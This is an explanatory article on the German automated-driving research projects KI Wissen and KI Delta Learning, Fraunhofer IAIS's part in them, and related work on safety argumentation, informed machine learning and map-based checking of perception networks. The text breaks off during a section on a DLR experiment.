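# Fraunhofer IAIS and the German automated-driving projects KI Wissen and KI Delta Learning

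## What were the two projects, and what part did Fraunhofer IAIS have in them?

KI Wissen ("AI knowledge") and KI Delta Learning were German research projects on machine learning for automated driving that ran in the early 2020s. In each, companies from the car industry worked with universities and research institutes, and the federal economics ministry paid a large part of the cost. The goal of KI Wissen was to build what people already know, such as traffic rules and the laws of physics, into systems that otherwise learn only from data. The goal of KI Delta Learning was to adapt trained systems efficiently to new conditions, such as a different country, a different camera, or rain instead of sun.

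The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), in Sankt Augustin, is part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German applied-research organisation. IAIS was a partner in KI Wissen. No public record of an IAIS role in KI Delta Learning has been found. The institute's most prominent role was in a sister project, KI Absicherung ("AI safeguarding"), which it helped to lead. That project worked out how to argue that a learned pedestrian detector is safe.

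### How a driving system learns to perceive

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a description of the road, such as where the pedestrians are. Engineers train a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images rather than writing rules for what they look like. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers feed it images in which people have already marked the pedestrians, and the training software compares its output with the markings and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the parameters capture the typical appearance of road users, obstacles and road markings, as the German Aerospace Center (DLR) explains in *KI-DeltaLearning*.

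For a pedestrian, a detector usually outputs a box around the person and a probability that the box contains one. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022), a joint survey of the field by the KI Wissen partners, describes the main designs. One-stage detectors compute boxes and probabilities in a single pass. Two-stage detectors pick out promising regions of the image and then classify each region, which makes them more accurate but slower.

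All this takes a lot of data, and the data are expensive. According to *AI Delta Learning*, a 2021 article in Porsche's engineering magazine, a person needs an hour or more to label one snapshot of city traffic. An engineer quoted in the article put the training of one "autopilot" at 70,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

KI Wissen started from situations missing from such data. Wörmann and colleagues give the example of a car about to hit someone. No real dataset contains enough such scenes, and collecting them would be unethical as well as costly, so developers have to simulate them. In *Hybrid AI methods for more security and data efficiency*, the Munich research institute fortiss, another partner, also objects that networks need a lot of resources to learn many basic relationships from data, although general knowledge or physics already supplies them.

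KI Delta Learning started from the problem that systems perform worse when conditions change. Its researchers used "domain" for a set of conditions from which data come, and "delta" for the difference between a familiar domain and a new one. According to the University of Stuttgart's *New and efficient AI training methods* (2023), a system may work reliably for motorway driving in good weather and still need retraining for the same motorway in rain. According to Porsche's article, if engineers replace a two-megapixel camera with an eight-megapixel one, the network needs millions of new images, even though a tree still looks like a tree.

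Porsche's claim that such changes require training from scratch is probably too strong, since developers can also continue training an existing network. Wörmann and colleagues describe a more careful test by Hasan and colleagues, who ran pedestrian detectors on datasets other than the ones used to train them. Detectors designed specifically for pedestrians did worse than a well-trained general-purpose detector. Results improved when the researchers trained first on large, varied datasets and then on smaller ones closer to the target. Wörmann and colleagues blame the narrowness of the usual pedestrian datasets. If they are right, the two weaknesses have much the same cause, which is that the training data did not cover a situation the network has to handle, whether a rare event or an ordinary street in the rain.

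### The KI Familie

KI Wissen and KI Delta Learning belonged to the KI Familie ("AI family"), a group of four projects that grew out of an initiative of the German car industry association VDA. According to DLR's *KI-Familie*, the other two were KI Absicherung and KI Data Tooling, and all four received funding from the economics ministry. KI Data Tooling ran from April 2020 to December 2023 and was meant to build a continuous pipeline for training data, according to DLR's final report, *KI Data Tooling*.

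Most of the figures for the other three projects come from participants. Those for KI Absicherung are from Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, and those for KI Delta Learning are from *AI is preparing autonomous driving for different environmental scenarios* (2020), by the radar maker InnoSenT. The figures for KI Wissen are from Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024), except the funding figure, which is from Automotive Agentur's project profile, *Projektsteckbrief Autonomes Fahren*.

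| | KI Absicherung | KI Delta Learning | KI Wissen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 2019 to June 2022 | January 2020 to December 2022 | January 2021 to December 2023 (or March 2024) |
| Leader | Volkswagen, with IAIS as co-leader | Mercedes-Benz | Continental |
| Partners | 24 | 19, later 18, then 17 | 15 or 16 |
| Total budget | €41 million | about €27 million | over €25 million |
| Ministry funding | €19.2 million | €16.22 million according to InnoSenT, about €18 million according to DLR | €17.4 million |

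InnoSenT and DLR give funding figures for KI Delta Learning that differ by nearly two million euros, and neither explains the difference. InnoSenT's figure is more exact, but it dates from the end of the first year, and the ministry may have changed the grant afterwards. For KI Wissen, the Automotive Agentur gives December 2023 as the end, while fortiss' *KI Wissen* gives 31 March 2024. A three-month extension is the most likely explanation, since fortiss also gives the project's length as 39 months and the partners held their final event in Frankfurt on 21 and 22 March 2024.

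Continental and fortiss report 15 partners in KI Wissen, but Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI-Wissen* reports 16. The extra partner could be Saarland University, which has an author on the joint survey but is not on the Automotive Agentur's list.

KI Wissen and KI Delta Learning were only loosely follow-ups to KI Absicherung, because neither could start from its finished results. KI Delta Learning began six months after KI Absicherung, which still had two and a half years to run. All three projects were under way from January 2021 to June 2022.

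The partners tried to share results during the projects. DLR took part in all four and, within KI Data Tooling, was responsible for connecting them. Continental reported that companies could benefit from the whole cluster without joining every project. That makes it harder to trace who influenced whom, because an idea from IAIS could have reached KI Delta Learning without IAIS being a member.

A successor in the proper sense came later. Safe AI Engineering started in March 2025 with a budget of €34.5 million and is due to run until February 2028. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes it as building on the results of KI Absicherung, again with pedestrian detection as the test case. (IKS is the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, a different institute from IAIS.)

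### IAIS and the safety argument of KI Absicherung

In KI Absicherung, IAIS was deputy leader under Volkswagen and scientific coordinator of all 24 partners. The partners took on the problem that carmakers had no accepted way to show that a neural network is safe enough for the road.

Fabian Hüger of Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD described the difficulty in a talk, *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021). Test driving alone cannot make safety plausible, especially when updates keep changing the software. ISO 26262, the established standard for car electronics, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems and at the time had nothing specific on machine learning. But a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when every circuit works and the program runs exactly as its developers built it.

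The partners' answer was a "safety argumentation", a structured case with a main claim at the top (roughly, that the detector is acceptably safe under stated conditions), smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the overall method. Its first author, Michael Mock, worked at IAIS.

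The work begins by specifying the detector and the conditions it has to operate in. Safety engineers analyse what could go wrong and derive safety goals and requirements from that. Meanwhile, machine-learning specialists list the known shortcomings of deep neural networks (DNNs) that could endanger someone, which the project called "DNN-specific safety concerns". For each concern, they choose a countermeasure and a metric for checking whether it works. The results then go into the argument as evidence.

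Hüger gives brittleness as an example. A network is brittle if a modest disturbance of the image, such as noise or blur, spoils its output. The detector is required to keep performing under reasonable disturbances, and the engineers determine what is reasonable from the operating conditions, the data and the sensor's specifications. The metric is performance on deliberately corrupted images. One countermeasure is AugMix, a training technique that blends several distorted versions of an image into one training example. The team tested the trained network on 14 kinds of corruption that were not used in training, and Hüger reported better robustness and generalisation.

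A network can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. To address this, the team used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the computation many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and takes the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. Engineers can use the method during development or in the moving car.

By September 2021 the project had about 80 such mechanisms in development or evaluation. It gave the developer of a method a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" to keep the two professions talking and help turn the method into part of the safety case. Several partners contributed perception functions. Opel's drew flat boxes around pedestrians, BMW's drew three-dimensional ones, and Heidelberg University's estimated body pose. Much of the material was synthetic. According to Fraunhofer IKS, one of the five sub-projects generated artificial street scenes,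 including rare and awkward cases, for training and testing.

IAIS reports an industry consensus on how to build an evidence-based safety argument, with results going to the standards bodies working on automated driving. That is a real achievement for competing companies, but the consensus is about method, meaning what evidence engineers should gather and where it belongs in the argument. It does not by itself settle how robust a detector must be before it should be allowed to drive. That question was evidently still open in 2025, because deriving acceptance criteria from the standards is one of the tasks Fraunhofer IKS took on in Safe AI Engineering.

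### The record on KI Wissen and KI Delta Learning

Fraunhofer IAIS's membership of KI Wissen is well documented. The Automotive Agentur lists Fraunhofer FOKUS and Fraunhofer IAIS separately in its list of 15 partners. The survey by Wörmann and colleagues acknowledges KI Wissen funding, and 11 of its 52 authors share the Fraunhofer affiliation "FOKUS & IAIS".

It is harder to establish what IAIS did there. The two institutes share an affiliation, so readers can easily credit one with the other's work. FOKUS says it turned road traffic law into a form that a machine can process and combined it with learned models, including for cases where a driver has to break a rule, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a deer. FOKUS does not attribute any of this work to IAIS in its description.

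Continental divided the technical work of KI Wissen into four sub-projects: building knowledge into models, extracting knowledge from trained models, checking whether outputs conform to knowledge, and demonstrating the results in three use cases. e:fs TechHub's *KI Wissen*, the final report of an engineering company that was a partner in the project, describes individual work packages and identifies a causal model of physical relationships as the firm's main contribution. No similar report showing what IAIS did has been found. The entry in the Fraunhofer publication database, Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *KI Wissen*, gives little beyond the project's title and funder. The best remaining evidence is the research papers that IAIS staff wrote with KI Wissen funding.

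The available evidence suggests that Fraunhofer IAIS was not a partner in KI Delta Learning. InnoSenT's list of December 2020 has 19 partners: ten companies, six universities and three research institutes (DLR, FZI and OFFIS). None is a Fraunhofer institute. The number of partners then fell to 18 in InnoSenT's mid-term report (2021) and to 17 in the University of Stuttgart's report on the final presentation in March 2023. IAIS could still have joined as other partners left, but no later list that includes it has been found, nor has a final report that mentions it or an IAIS paper that acknowledges the project's funding.

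This is fairly good evidence that IAIS was not a formal partner, since one would expect a partner list to include it, but much weaker evidence that it had no informal influence. Nine of the 19 partners in KI Delta Learning, including Volkswagen, BMW, Bosch and the University of Wuppertal, were also partners in KI Absicherung, where IAIS coordinated the science.

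## How can knowledge be built into a model, and what did IAIS researchers find?

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), the best-known work by IAIS researchers on this question, surveys and classifies the existing methods. Nine of its 14 authors worked at IAIS and the other five at three other Fraunhofer institutes. They first posted it almost two years before KI Wissen started and finished revising it in May 2021. It did not grow out of the project, and an earlier version credits a Fraunhofer research centre and a competence centre funded by the federal research ministry.

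### The taxonomy

Von Rueden and colleagues define informed machine learning as learning from data together with prior knowledge. The knowledge must come from an independent source, have a formal representation (such as an equation or a logic rule) and enter the learning process explicitly.

Ordinary machine learning also uses knowledge, since people must know what a pedestrian looks like to draw a box around one. But the labels contain that knowledge only implicitly, which makes it harder to read, correct or reuse elsewhere than a traffic rule written as logic.

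The taxonomy sorts methods by where the knowledge comes from, how people write it down and where it enters the model. Scientific knowledge, such as the laws of motion, usually takes the form of algebraic equations, differential equations or simulation results. World knowledge means facts about everyday life that almost everyone knows. Researchers mostly express it as logic rules, knowledge graphs (networks of concepts joined by relations, such as "man wears shirt") or spatial invariances (a car is still a car when it appears further to the left). Expert knowledge is the less formal experience of specialists and tends to enter as probabilities or direct human feedback.

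There are four places where any of this can enter: the training data, the model's architecture, the training objective and the finished model's output.

Engineers can build knowledge into the training data by simulating street scenes in chosen weather and lighting and adding the images to real ones. The network receives the simulator's physics through these images. The earlier version of the survey excludes models that learn only from simulated data, because informed learning also needs real data.

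The architecture determines which functions a network can learn. The survey illustrates this with a photograph of a pedestrian crossing and a small knowledge graph that links "person", "car", "street", "crossing" and "stop sign". Once the network has detected some of these objects, a graph component passes that information along the links to help the network recognise the rest.

*Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction* (2023) gives an example of building knowledge into the training objective of a model that predicts where road users will go next. This prior knowledge acts as a soft constraint, which pulls the model towards expected behaviour without ruling out exceptions.

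Finally, developers can leave the training unchanged and check the network's output. For example, they can compare the regions it marks as road with a street map, then discard or flag predictions that contradict the map.

Most of the papers in the survey build knowledge into the architecture or the training objective, usually to improve accuracy. Researchers who add it to the training data mainly want to train with less data, while those who check outputs against it mainly want knowledge conformity, meaning that the output agrees with the stated knowledge. Where the knowledge is added matters for safety. Adding it to the data or the training objective makes violations less likely but doesn't prevent them, so a network that learned a rule in training can still break it on the road.

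### A knowledge loss with numbers

Engineers call the error that training reduces the "loss". The formula in the survey adds up an error on the labels, a term that discourages needlessly complicated functions, and a term for violated knowledge, each with its own weight. Without the middle term, and with the weight on the labels set to 1, it becomes:

total loss = data loss + λ × knowledge loss

The weight λ determines how much a violation of the knowledge counts compared with a mismatch with the labels.

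Suppose a network predicts how far a pedestrian will move in the next second. In the recording, the pedestrian moves 4 metres, but the engineers have added a rule that pedestrians move at most 3 metres in a second. For a prediction of p metres, the data loss is (p − 4)². The knowledge loss is (p − 3)² if p is above 3, and zero otherwise.

| Prediction | Data loss | Knowledge loss | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 9 |
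|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 m | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3.5 m | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.5** | 2.5 |
| 3.1 m | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 | **0.9** |
| 3.0 m | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without the rule, the best prediction is 4 metres. With λ = 1 it is 3.5 metres, and with λ = 9 it is 3.1 metres.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the recording shows 4 metres. If the tracking software jumped from one person to another, the rule has partly corrected a bad label. If the pedestrian was sprinting, the label was right and the rule has made the model worse in a case where accurate prediction is especially important. Yang and Ren (2022) analysed this trade-off between labels and knowledge mathematically in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*. In practice, someone still has to choose λ, which means deciding how far to trust the rule.

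The knowledge loss depends only on the input and the prediction, so engineers can compute it on unlabelled recordings. This could save much of the cost of labelling.

A logic rule is either true or false, but training needs a quantity that it can reduce gradually, so researchers replace "and" and "not" with arithmetic on probabilities. For example, the rule "if there is a cyclist, there is a bicycle" is violated by a cyclist without a bicycle. If the network gives the cyclist a probability of 0.9 and the bicycle 0.6, one common choice measures the violation as 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. Raising the bicycle's probability to 0.8 halves the violation, but so does lowering the cyclist's to 0.45. The rule doesn't show which probability is wrong, so only the labels keep the network from reducing the violation by lowering the probability of a real cyclist.

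### Informed pre-training

Each new rule or equation usually needs its own loss term or change to the architecture. IAIS researchers looked for a more general method. In *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge*, von Rueden, Houben and colleagues (2022) proposed pre-training a network on this knowledge before training it on real data.

Pre-training itself is standard practice. Instead of starting with random parameters, developers start with a network that has already learned from a large collection such as ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. The IAIS team used a very small collection of "knowledge prototypes" instead. For traffic signs, the procedure was as follows:

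1. Turn the formal knowledge into images. The official drawing of each sign gives one clean prototype per class.
2. Make variants of each prototype by rescaling it, shifting it slightly and rotating it by up to five degrees. The team made up to 100 per class.
3. Train the network on these images until the loss is close to zero.
4. Keep the resulting parameters as the starting point and continue training on real photographs ("fine-tuning").

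In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned AlexNet, an eight-layer image network from 2012, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They used about 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the training photographs and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs.

| Starting point | 0.1% of data | 1% | 10% | 100% |
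|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 16.6 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 2.5 | 59.0 ± 4.8 | 94.8 ± 0.5 |
| Prototypes | 24.5 ± 6.6 | 76.0 ± 3.7 | 67.9 ± 5.9 | 95.5 ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet | 28.5 ± 1.1 | 76.3 ± 1.7 | 62.3 ± 3.8 | 96.9 ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet, then prototypes | 41.7 ± 2.7 | 85.5 ± 1.9 | 74.4 ± 3.4 | 97.3 ± 0.2 |

With 1% of the data, pre-training on the prototypes raised accuracy by 11 points, about as much as ImageNet did, even though there were only 4,300 prototype images (100 variants of 43 drawings). Adding the prototypes after ImageNet pre-training gave another 9 points with 1% of the data and 13 points with 0.1%.

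With all the data, the prototypes added 0.7 points to the accuracy from a random start and less than 0.4 to the accuracy from an ImageNet start. The researchers say the accuracy with prototypes was within one standard deviation of the accuracy from a random start. Over ten runs, the average differences may well be real, but they are too small to matter much. With 0.1% of the data, the prototypes raised the average by 8 points but made the results vary much more between runs, so a developer who trained the model only once could have gained very little.

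Accuracy drops between the 1% and 10% subsets because of how the researchers drew them. The two smaller subsets consist of individual images, while the two larger ones consist of sequences of 30 images of the same scene, so the 10% subset has more images but fewer different scenes. The drop shows that more images do not necessarily make a model more accurate.

Accuracy sometimes fell when the researchers made variants of ordinary data samples instead of prototypes, which suggests that the clean drawings matter, not just the extra training on distorted images. Mixing the prototypes into the real training data also helped. Combining this with pre-training usually worked best, although pre-training alone worked better when there were very few digit images.

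### Changed data and the layers that carry the gain

The team repeated the experiment with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Prototypes improved accuracy by 4 to 5 points with only 50 training images, but made almost no difference with the full collection.

The researchers then tested the MNIST networks on digits from USPS, a collection whose images look somewhat different. The prototypes now gave an advantage of nearly 15 points with the smallest training set, and still about 5 points with the full one.

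This is arguably the paper's most interesting result for automated driving. A developer with plenty of data who tested only on the familiar kind of digits would have seen no reason to use prototypes. The benefit appeared only when the data changed, which is the situation KI Delta Learning was set up to handle. However, the result comes from a single pair of digit collections, and a change of handwriting is very different from a change of weather.

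To find out which layers produced the benefit, the team kept the first layers of a pre-trained AlexNet and reset the rest to random values. They varied the number of layers kept from none to all eight and fine-tuned each version on 1% of the sign data. After ImageNet pre-training, the gain came from the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and textures. Accuracy was highest when the first five layers were kept, and keeping more made it slightly worse. After prototype pre-training, the gain came from the middle and late layers.

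The researchers conclude that prototypes transfer "semantic" knowledge, meaning knowledge of what the signs are rather than of what images in general look like. That fits the data, but there is a more mundane explanation for at least part of the result. A network's last layers turn features into the classes of its task. The prototypes have the same classes as the real signs, so those layers are useful from the start, whereas ImageNet's classes are mostly animals, household objects and the like. A fairer test would pre-train on real photographs of the same signs and check whether the late layers also account for the gain there.

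### How far the results reach

The experiments used small images that each contain one sign or digit. The network had to classify the sign, but not locate it in a street scene, estimate its distance or detect that it was partly hidden. AlexNet was ten years old in 2022, and newer networks are often pretrained on much larger image collections. These may well include drawings of traffic signs, in which case the prototypes would add less.

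Traffic signs are also unusually well suited to this approach, because the official drawing that supplies the knowledge looks almost the same as the sign itself. There is no such drawing for pedestrians. The researchers acknowledge that turning knowledge into prototypes may be difficult in other fields, and suggest geometric models as a next step.

A later paper looked at when such knowledge should help. Von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage (2023), in *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?*, treat knowledge, training data and new data as points in one space and compare the distances between them. For new conditions, they argue that

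error with knowledge − error without it ∝ C + (distance from knowledge to new data) − (distance from training data to new data)

where C is a constant. The lower this value, the more the knowledge helps. It should therefore help most when it lies close to the new conditions and the training data lie far from them.

The researchers tested this on an artificial problem with three clusters of points, using a network with one hidden layer. They moved the "knowledge" and the new data in small steps, trained the network on six different amounts of data, and repeated each run ten times. The results matched the prediction, both for informed pre-training and for training on data and knowledge together.

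This is a plausible account of why prototypes helped with the USPS digits. The experiment is fairly weak evidence, though, because its "knowledge" consisted of extra points with class labels. Moving those points towards the new data gives the network training examples that resemble the test data, so an improvement is unsurprising. An engineer also can't measure the distance to conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

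The paper's proposal for reporting results is more immediately useful. Researchers would plot accuracy against the amount of data and report the area under the curve, instead of picking one amount. Drawing straight lines between the results for the four data sizes in the traffic-sign experiment gives an average gain from prototypes over a random start of about 5 points, well below the 11-point figure. Even this average depends heavily on the range between 10% and 100% of the data, where the team took no measurements.

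Informed pre-training is IAIS research on the subject of KI Wissen, but the available evidence gives no good basis for calling it a project result. Although three of its five authors also co-wrote the project's survey, the preprint lists no funder. In 2023 the team posted a revised version, *Informed Pre-Training of Neural Networks using Prototypes from Prior Knowledge*, with Jochen Garcke as an additional author. This version also seems to have remained a preprint, and the library record of von Rueden's doctoral thesis from the same year identifies the work only by its preprint address. The 2023 paper on distances is a separate work that acknowledges the Lamarr Institute, a machine-learning institute funded by the research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

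### Language models as a source of knowledge

The taxonomy is still in use. Bauckhage (2025) sorts the contributions to a book on informed machine learning by it in the opening chapter, *Introduction and Overview*. However, researchers now get the knowledge from different sources.

*Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) reviews the methods for predicting what other road users will do and planning the car's own path. Hand-built knowledge graphs are still useful. One system, SemanticFormer, uses a graph of road users, lanes and signs to improve existing predictors by 4 to 5%. But experts have to build and maintain such graphs, which work poorly in situations that nobody foresaw. Formal logic offers the strongest safety guarantees but requires heavy computation. Researchers also build traffic rules into diffusion models, which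 generate many possible paths by gradually refining random noise, but it is hard to enforce the rules strictly while keeping the paths varied.

Large language models can take knowledge directly from text. The LLaDA system reads local drivers' handbooks and adapts its driving instructions to the area's customs and laws. Another system searches regional traffic regulations for relevant passages, and a language model then judges whether a planned manoeuvre complies with them. Manas and Paschke write that the models used in this second approach are slow for a moving car and sometimes make things up.

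A language model that judges manoeuvres from memory hardly fits the IAIS definition of informed machine learning. Its knowledge comes from training data and is stored in its parameters, so nobody can inspect it separately, and it can be wrong in the same ways as any other learned output. TR2MTL, another system in the review, avoids much of this problem by using a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. The translation may contain mistakes, but a person can check the formula once, before any car uses it.

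## What did KI Wissen deliver, and can knowledge catch a model's errors?

KI Wissen produced a large literature survey, 17 patent applications and demonstrations, but the partners' public summaries contain almost no measurements. The best evidence on whether stated knowledge can catch a network's errors comes from two studies by partner institutes. IAIS compared a network's output with street maps, with other funding, and DLR ran an experiment on braking that drew on experience from the project. The studies suggest that knowledge can catch some errors, provided it is complete enough and doesn't depend on the perception system that made the mistake.

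### Three strands and three use cases

The project's first strand, knowledge integration, covered the methods described in the previous section. In knowledge extraction, researchers instead try to express what a trained model has learned in human terms, for example as rules or as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. According to its *Case study KI Wissen*, fortiss separated features such as shape, colour and orientation as part of its work on interpretability.

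In the knowledge conformity strand, the partners aimed to build an automatic plausibility check. Continental saw uses for it in training and while the car is driving.

Continental doesn't name the project's three use cases in its closing announcement. They probably match the three "use case domains" in the partners' survey, which are perception (especially pedestrian detection), situation interpretation (predicting what other road users will do) and planning the car's own path. This fits the accounts of two partners, in which e:fs TechHub evaluated its methods on lane changes on multi-lane roads and fortiss tested its methods on pedestrian detection.

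At the final event in March 2024, the partners presented their work in talks, demonstrations and a poster session. Three fortiss researchers covered all three strands, according to fortiss' *Knowledge as the key to the future of autonomous driving*. The "tangible results" Continental reported were the patent applications, 13 of which were its own. A patent application shows that a company thinks an idea is new and worth protecting, but it isn't evidence that the idea makes a car safer.

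### What IAIS staff wrote in the survey

The survey by Wörmann and colleagues follows the same three strands and has additional chapters on representing knowledge and transferring it between tasks. It reviews research from around the world, so most of its results are not KI Wissen's own.

The survey lists authors for its sections, which helps to separate IAIS's contributions from those of FOKUS despite their joint affiliation. Laura von Rueden of IAIS and Maximilian Alexander Pintz wrote the section on knowledge losses and constraints with Tino Werner of DLR and Vera Stehr of the car supplier Valeo. Pintz is listed only under the joint affiliation, so the survey alone doesn't show which institute he worked for. Sebastian Houben and Kostadin Cvejoski are also among the survey's authors, but other people wrote the chapters on use cases and knowledge representation.

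In their section, von Rueden, Pintz and their co-authors distinguish hard constraints from soft ones, such as the knowledge loss in the pedestrian example above. Another soft constraint is an "off-road loss" for models that predict the paths of road users. It is the average distance between each predicted point and the nearest place where a vehicle can drive.

A hard constraint must always hold. In principle, an infinite weight on the penalty would guarantee this, but in practice engineers change the network's architecture or the training procedure. For instance, they may move the parameters back into the permitted region whenever a training step takes them outside it. This can take a lot of computation, and constraints that contradict each other make the calculation numerically unstable.

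A soft constraint can also have no effect, because the penalty stays at zero if the network never breaks a complicated rule during training. The section also describes a water-temperature model whose predictions had to follow the rule that density increases with depth. When researchers estimated its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which KI Absicherung also used, switching off random parts of the network produced physically impossible predictions. They solved the problem by building the density rule into the architecture.

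The section on formalising law has different authors: Denny Mattern and Tobias Scholl, who share the joint Fraunhofer affiliation, and Diogo Sasdelli of Saarland University. The section's subject matches Fraunhofer FOKUS's description of its task in the project, so the credit belongs to FOKUS rather than IAIS.

### From a rule to an alarm

A conformity check begins with a rule such as "do not cross a solid centre line", which someone has to translate into a formal language. Lawyers and computer scientists often use deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. In this notation, "crossing is forbidden" is equivalent to "not crossing is obligatory".

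The check also needs a description of the current scene, including the type of line, the car's position and its planned path. A program then tests whether the path crosses a line marked as solid. If it does, the program raises an alarm, and the car can reject the path or choose another. Wörmann and colleagues suggest using the same test to rank several possible paths by their legal consequences, or to penalise illegal plans during training.

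The check can fail because the rule is incomplete. In FOKUS's deer example, a program given only the basic rule would raise an alarm about the correct manoeuvre. Mattern, Sasdelli and Scholl therefore want legal logic to be "defeasible", meaning that further information can overturn a conclusion. They also report that researchers haven't agreed on the best formal language for this.

Another section of the survey proposes testing the translated law before anyone relies on it. Engineers would query the formal version and look for absurd answers, such as that a driver may endanger pedestrians to make way for an ambulance. This is sensible, but it only finds mistakes that someone thinks to ask about.

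A check can also fail because its description of the scene is wrong. If the camera network mistakes the solid line for a dashed one, the planned path looks legal and the check reports no violation. Similarly, a rule about keeping a safe distance from pedestrians can't be applied to a pedestrian the detector has missed. This is the more serious problem for perception, because the check relies on the output that contains the error and can't catch it without information from another source.

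### Checking a network against a street map

A street map is one such source. *Street-Map Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (von Rueden, Wirtz and colleagues, 2021), a study led by IAIS, compared the road that a network recognised in camera images with the road on OpenStreetMap, a free map built by volunteers. Volkswagen paid for the initial work, and the federal research ministry paid for the rest through ML2R, a competence centre for machine learning. KI Wissen did not fund the study. Two of the six authors worked at Volkswagen, including Fabian Hüger, whose talk on KI Absicherung is described in the first section.

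The network performed semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pavement. The check then worked as follows:

1. Transform the labelled image into a bird's-eye view.
2. Use the car's position and heading to fetch the surrounding map, then rotate and crop it to match the camera's field of view.
3. Lay one over the other and mark where they disagree about the road.
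4. Leave out areas that the network has labelled as vehicles, plants or anything else that could be hiding the road.

The team defined two scores:

IoS = overlap ÷ road area according to the network

IoM = overlap ÷ road area on the map, without the hidden parts

A low IoS (intersection over segmentation) suggests that the network has labelled something else as road, and a low IoM (intersection over map) suggests that it has missed part of the road. In one scene, the network classified a parking area on the left as road, which gave an IoS of 88.0% and an IoM of 97.2%. In another, it missed a junction on the right, which gave an IoS of 94.3% and an IoM of 90.3%.

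Typical scores were around 95%, so missing a whole side road lowered the score by only about five points. This leaves little room for errors in the map. If a road is 8 metres wide but the map shows it as 7, a perfect segmentation would have an IoS of 87.5%, slightly lower than the score for the parking area. OpenStreetMap often lacks exact widths and curves. *Towards Map-Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation Masks*, an earlier workshop paper by von Rueden, Wirtz and colleagues (2020), found that a missing curve on the map could make the network's error look larger than it was.

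The car's position was a bigger obstacle. The researchers used 3,475 scenes from Cityscapes, a standard collection of street images with hand-drawn labels, and found its GPS positions too inaccurate. They wrote an algorithm that tries many positions on nearby roads and keeps the one where the hand-labeled road best fits the map. They measured the fit with the Dice coefficient, which combines the two scores and runs from 0 to 1. The correction raised it from 0.50 to 0.88 on average.

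The team had already removed scenes with areas that cars and pedestrians share. Some of the others still fitted poorly, so the team kept only scenes with a Dice coefficient above the median of 0.91. At most about 1,740 scenes can have remained.

On these scenes, the check flagged every prediction whose Dice coefficient fell below a chosen threshold. The researchers compared the flagged regions with the network's true errors pixel by pixel, measuring precision (the share of flagged pixels that were real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that the check flagged). A stricter threshold flagged fewer scenes but improved both measures, and larger errors were easier to find. The researchers therefore recommend a medium threshold as a compromise between finding more errors and detecting them accurately.

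The researchers must have calculated recall only within the flagged scenes, because flagging fewer scenes could never raise recall if it covered every error in the dataset. The result therefore shows how well the check outlines an error in a scene it has already flagged, but not how many faulty scenes it misses.

The study also used human labels to correct the position and choose the scenes, and a moving car has no such labels. Von Rueden and colleagues acknowledge that a real application would need positions accurate to a few centimetres and would benefit from more detailed maps. They showed that a map can reveal real segmentation errors once it lines up with the image.

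Even then, the check isn't fully independent of the network, because it skips whatever the network labels as a vehicle or a plant. If the network mistakes a stretch of road for a hedge, the check treats that stretch as hidden and doesn't flag the error. A street map also can't reveal a missed pedestrian, since it shows only fixed features.

The method is probably most useful outside live driving. The 2020 paper suggests applying it to large amounts of unlabelled video, where a false alarm makes a person briefly check an image instead of making a car brake unnecessarily. It could also help developers test a network in regions missing from its training data, if a good map exists.

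### The partners' results

The fortiss case study reports better pedestrian detection and concludes that adding knowledge "significantly improves" safety, data efficiency and interpretability. These claims are plausible, but they come from a project participant. The study gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with a detector trained without the added knowledge, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

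The company e:fs built a structural causal model, a network of variables and equations that specifies what causes what. It developed ways to use this model in training and to trace the causes of a learned system's wrong decisions, and it evaluated the tracing methods on lane changes. Its summary gives no figures either.

A section of the survey by Stefan Matthes of fortiss and Tobias Latka of e:fs explains how such a model can answer "what if" questions. Suppose a car changed lanes and nearly hit another. The model first infers the unobserved circumstances from the recording. An engineer then changes one action, such as the moment of braking, and the model calculates the path that would have followed. This can help explain a mistake or produce extra training examples of dangerous situations. However, the answer's accuracy depends on the equations, and the explanation can't include a cause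 that is missing from the model.

DLR published the most detailed experiment. In *What does AI need to know to drive* (2025), Grundt, Rakow and colleagues asked how to tell whether added knowledge is relevant to a task. Their procedure tests whether the system behaves as the knowledge requires, whether it can still do what it could do before, and whether it meets the actual safety requirement.

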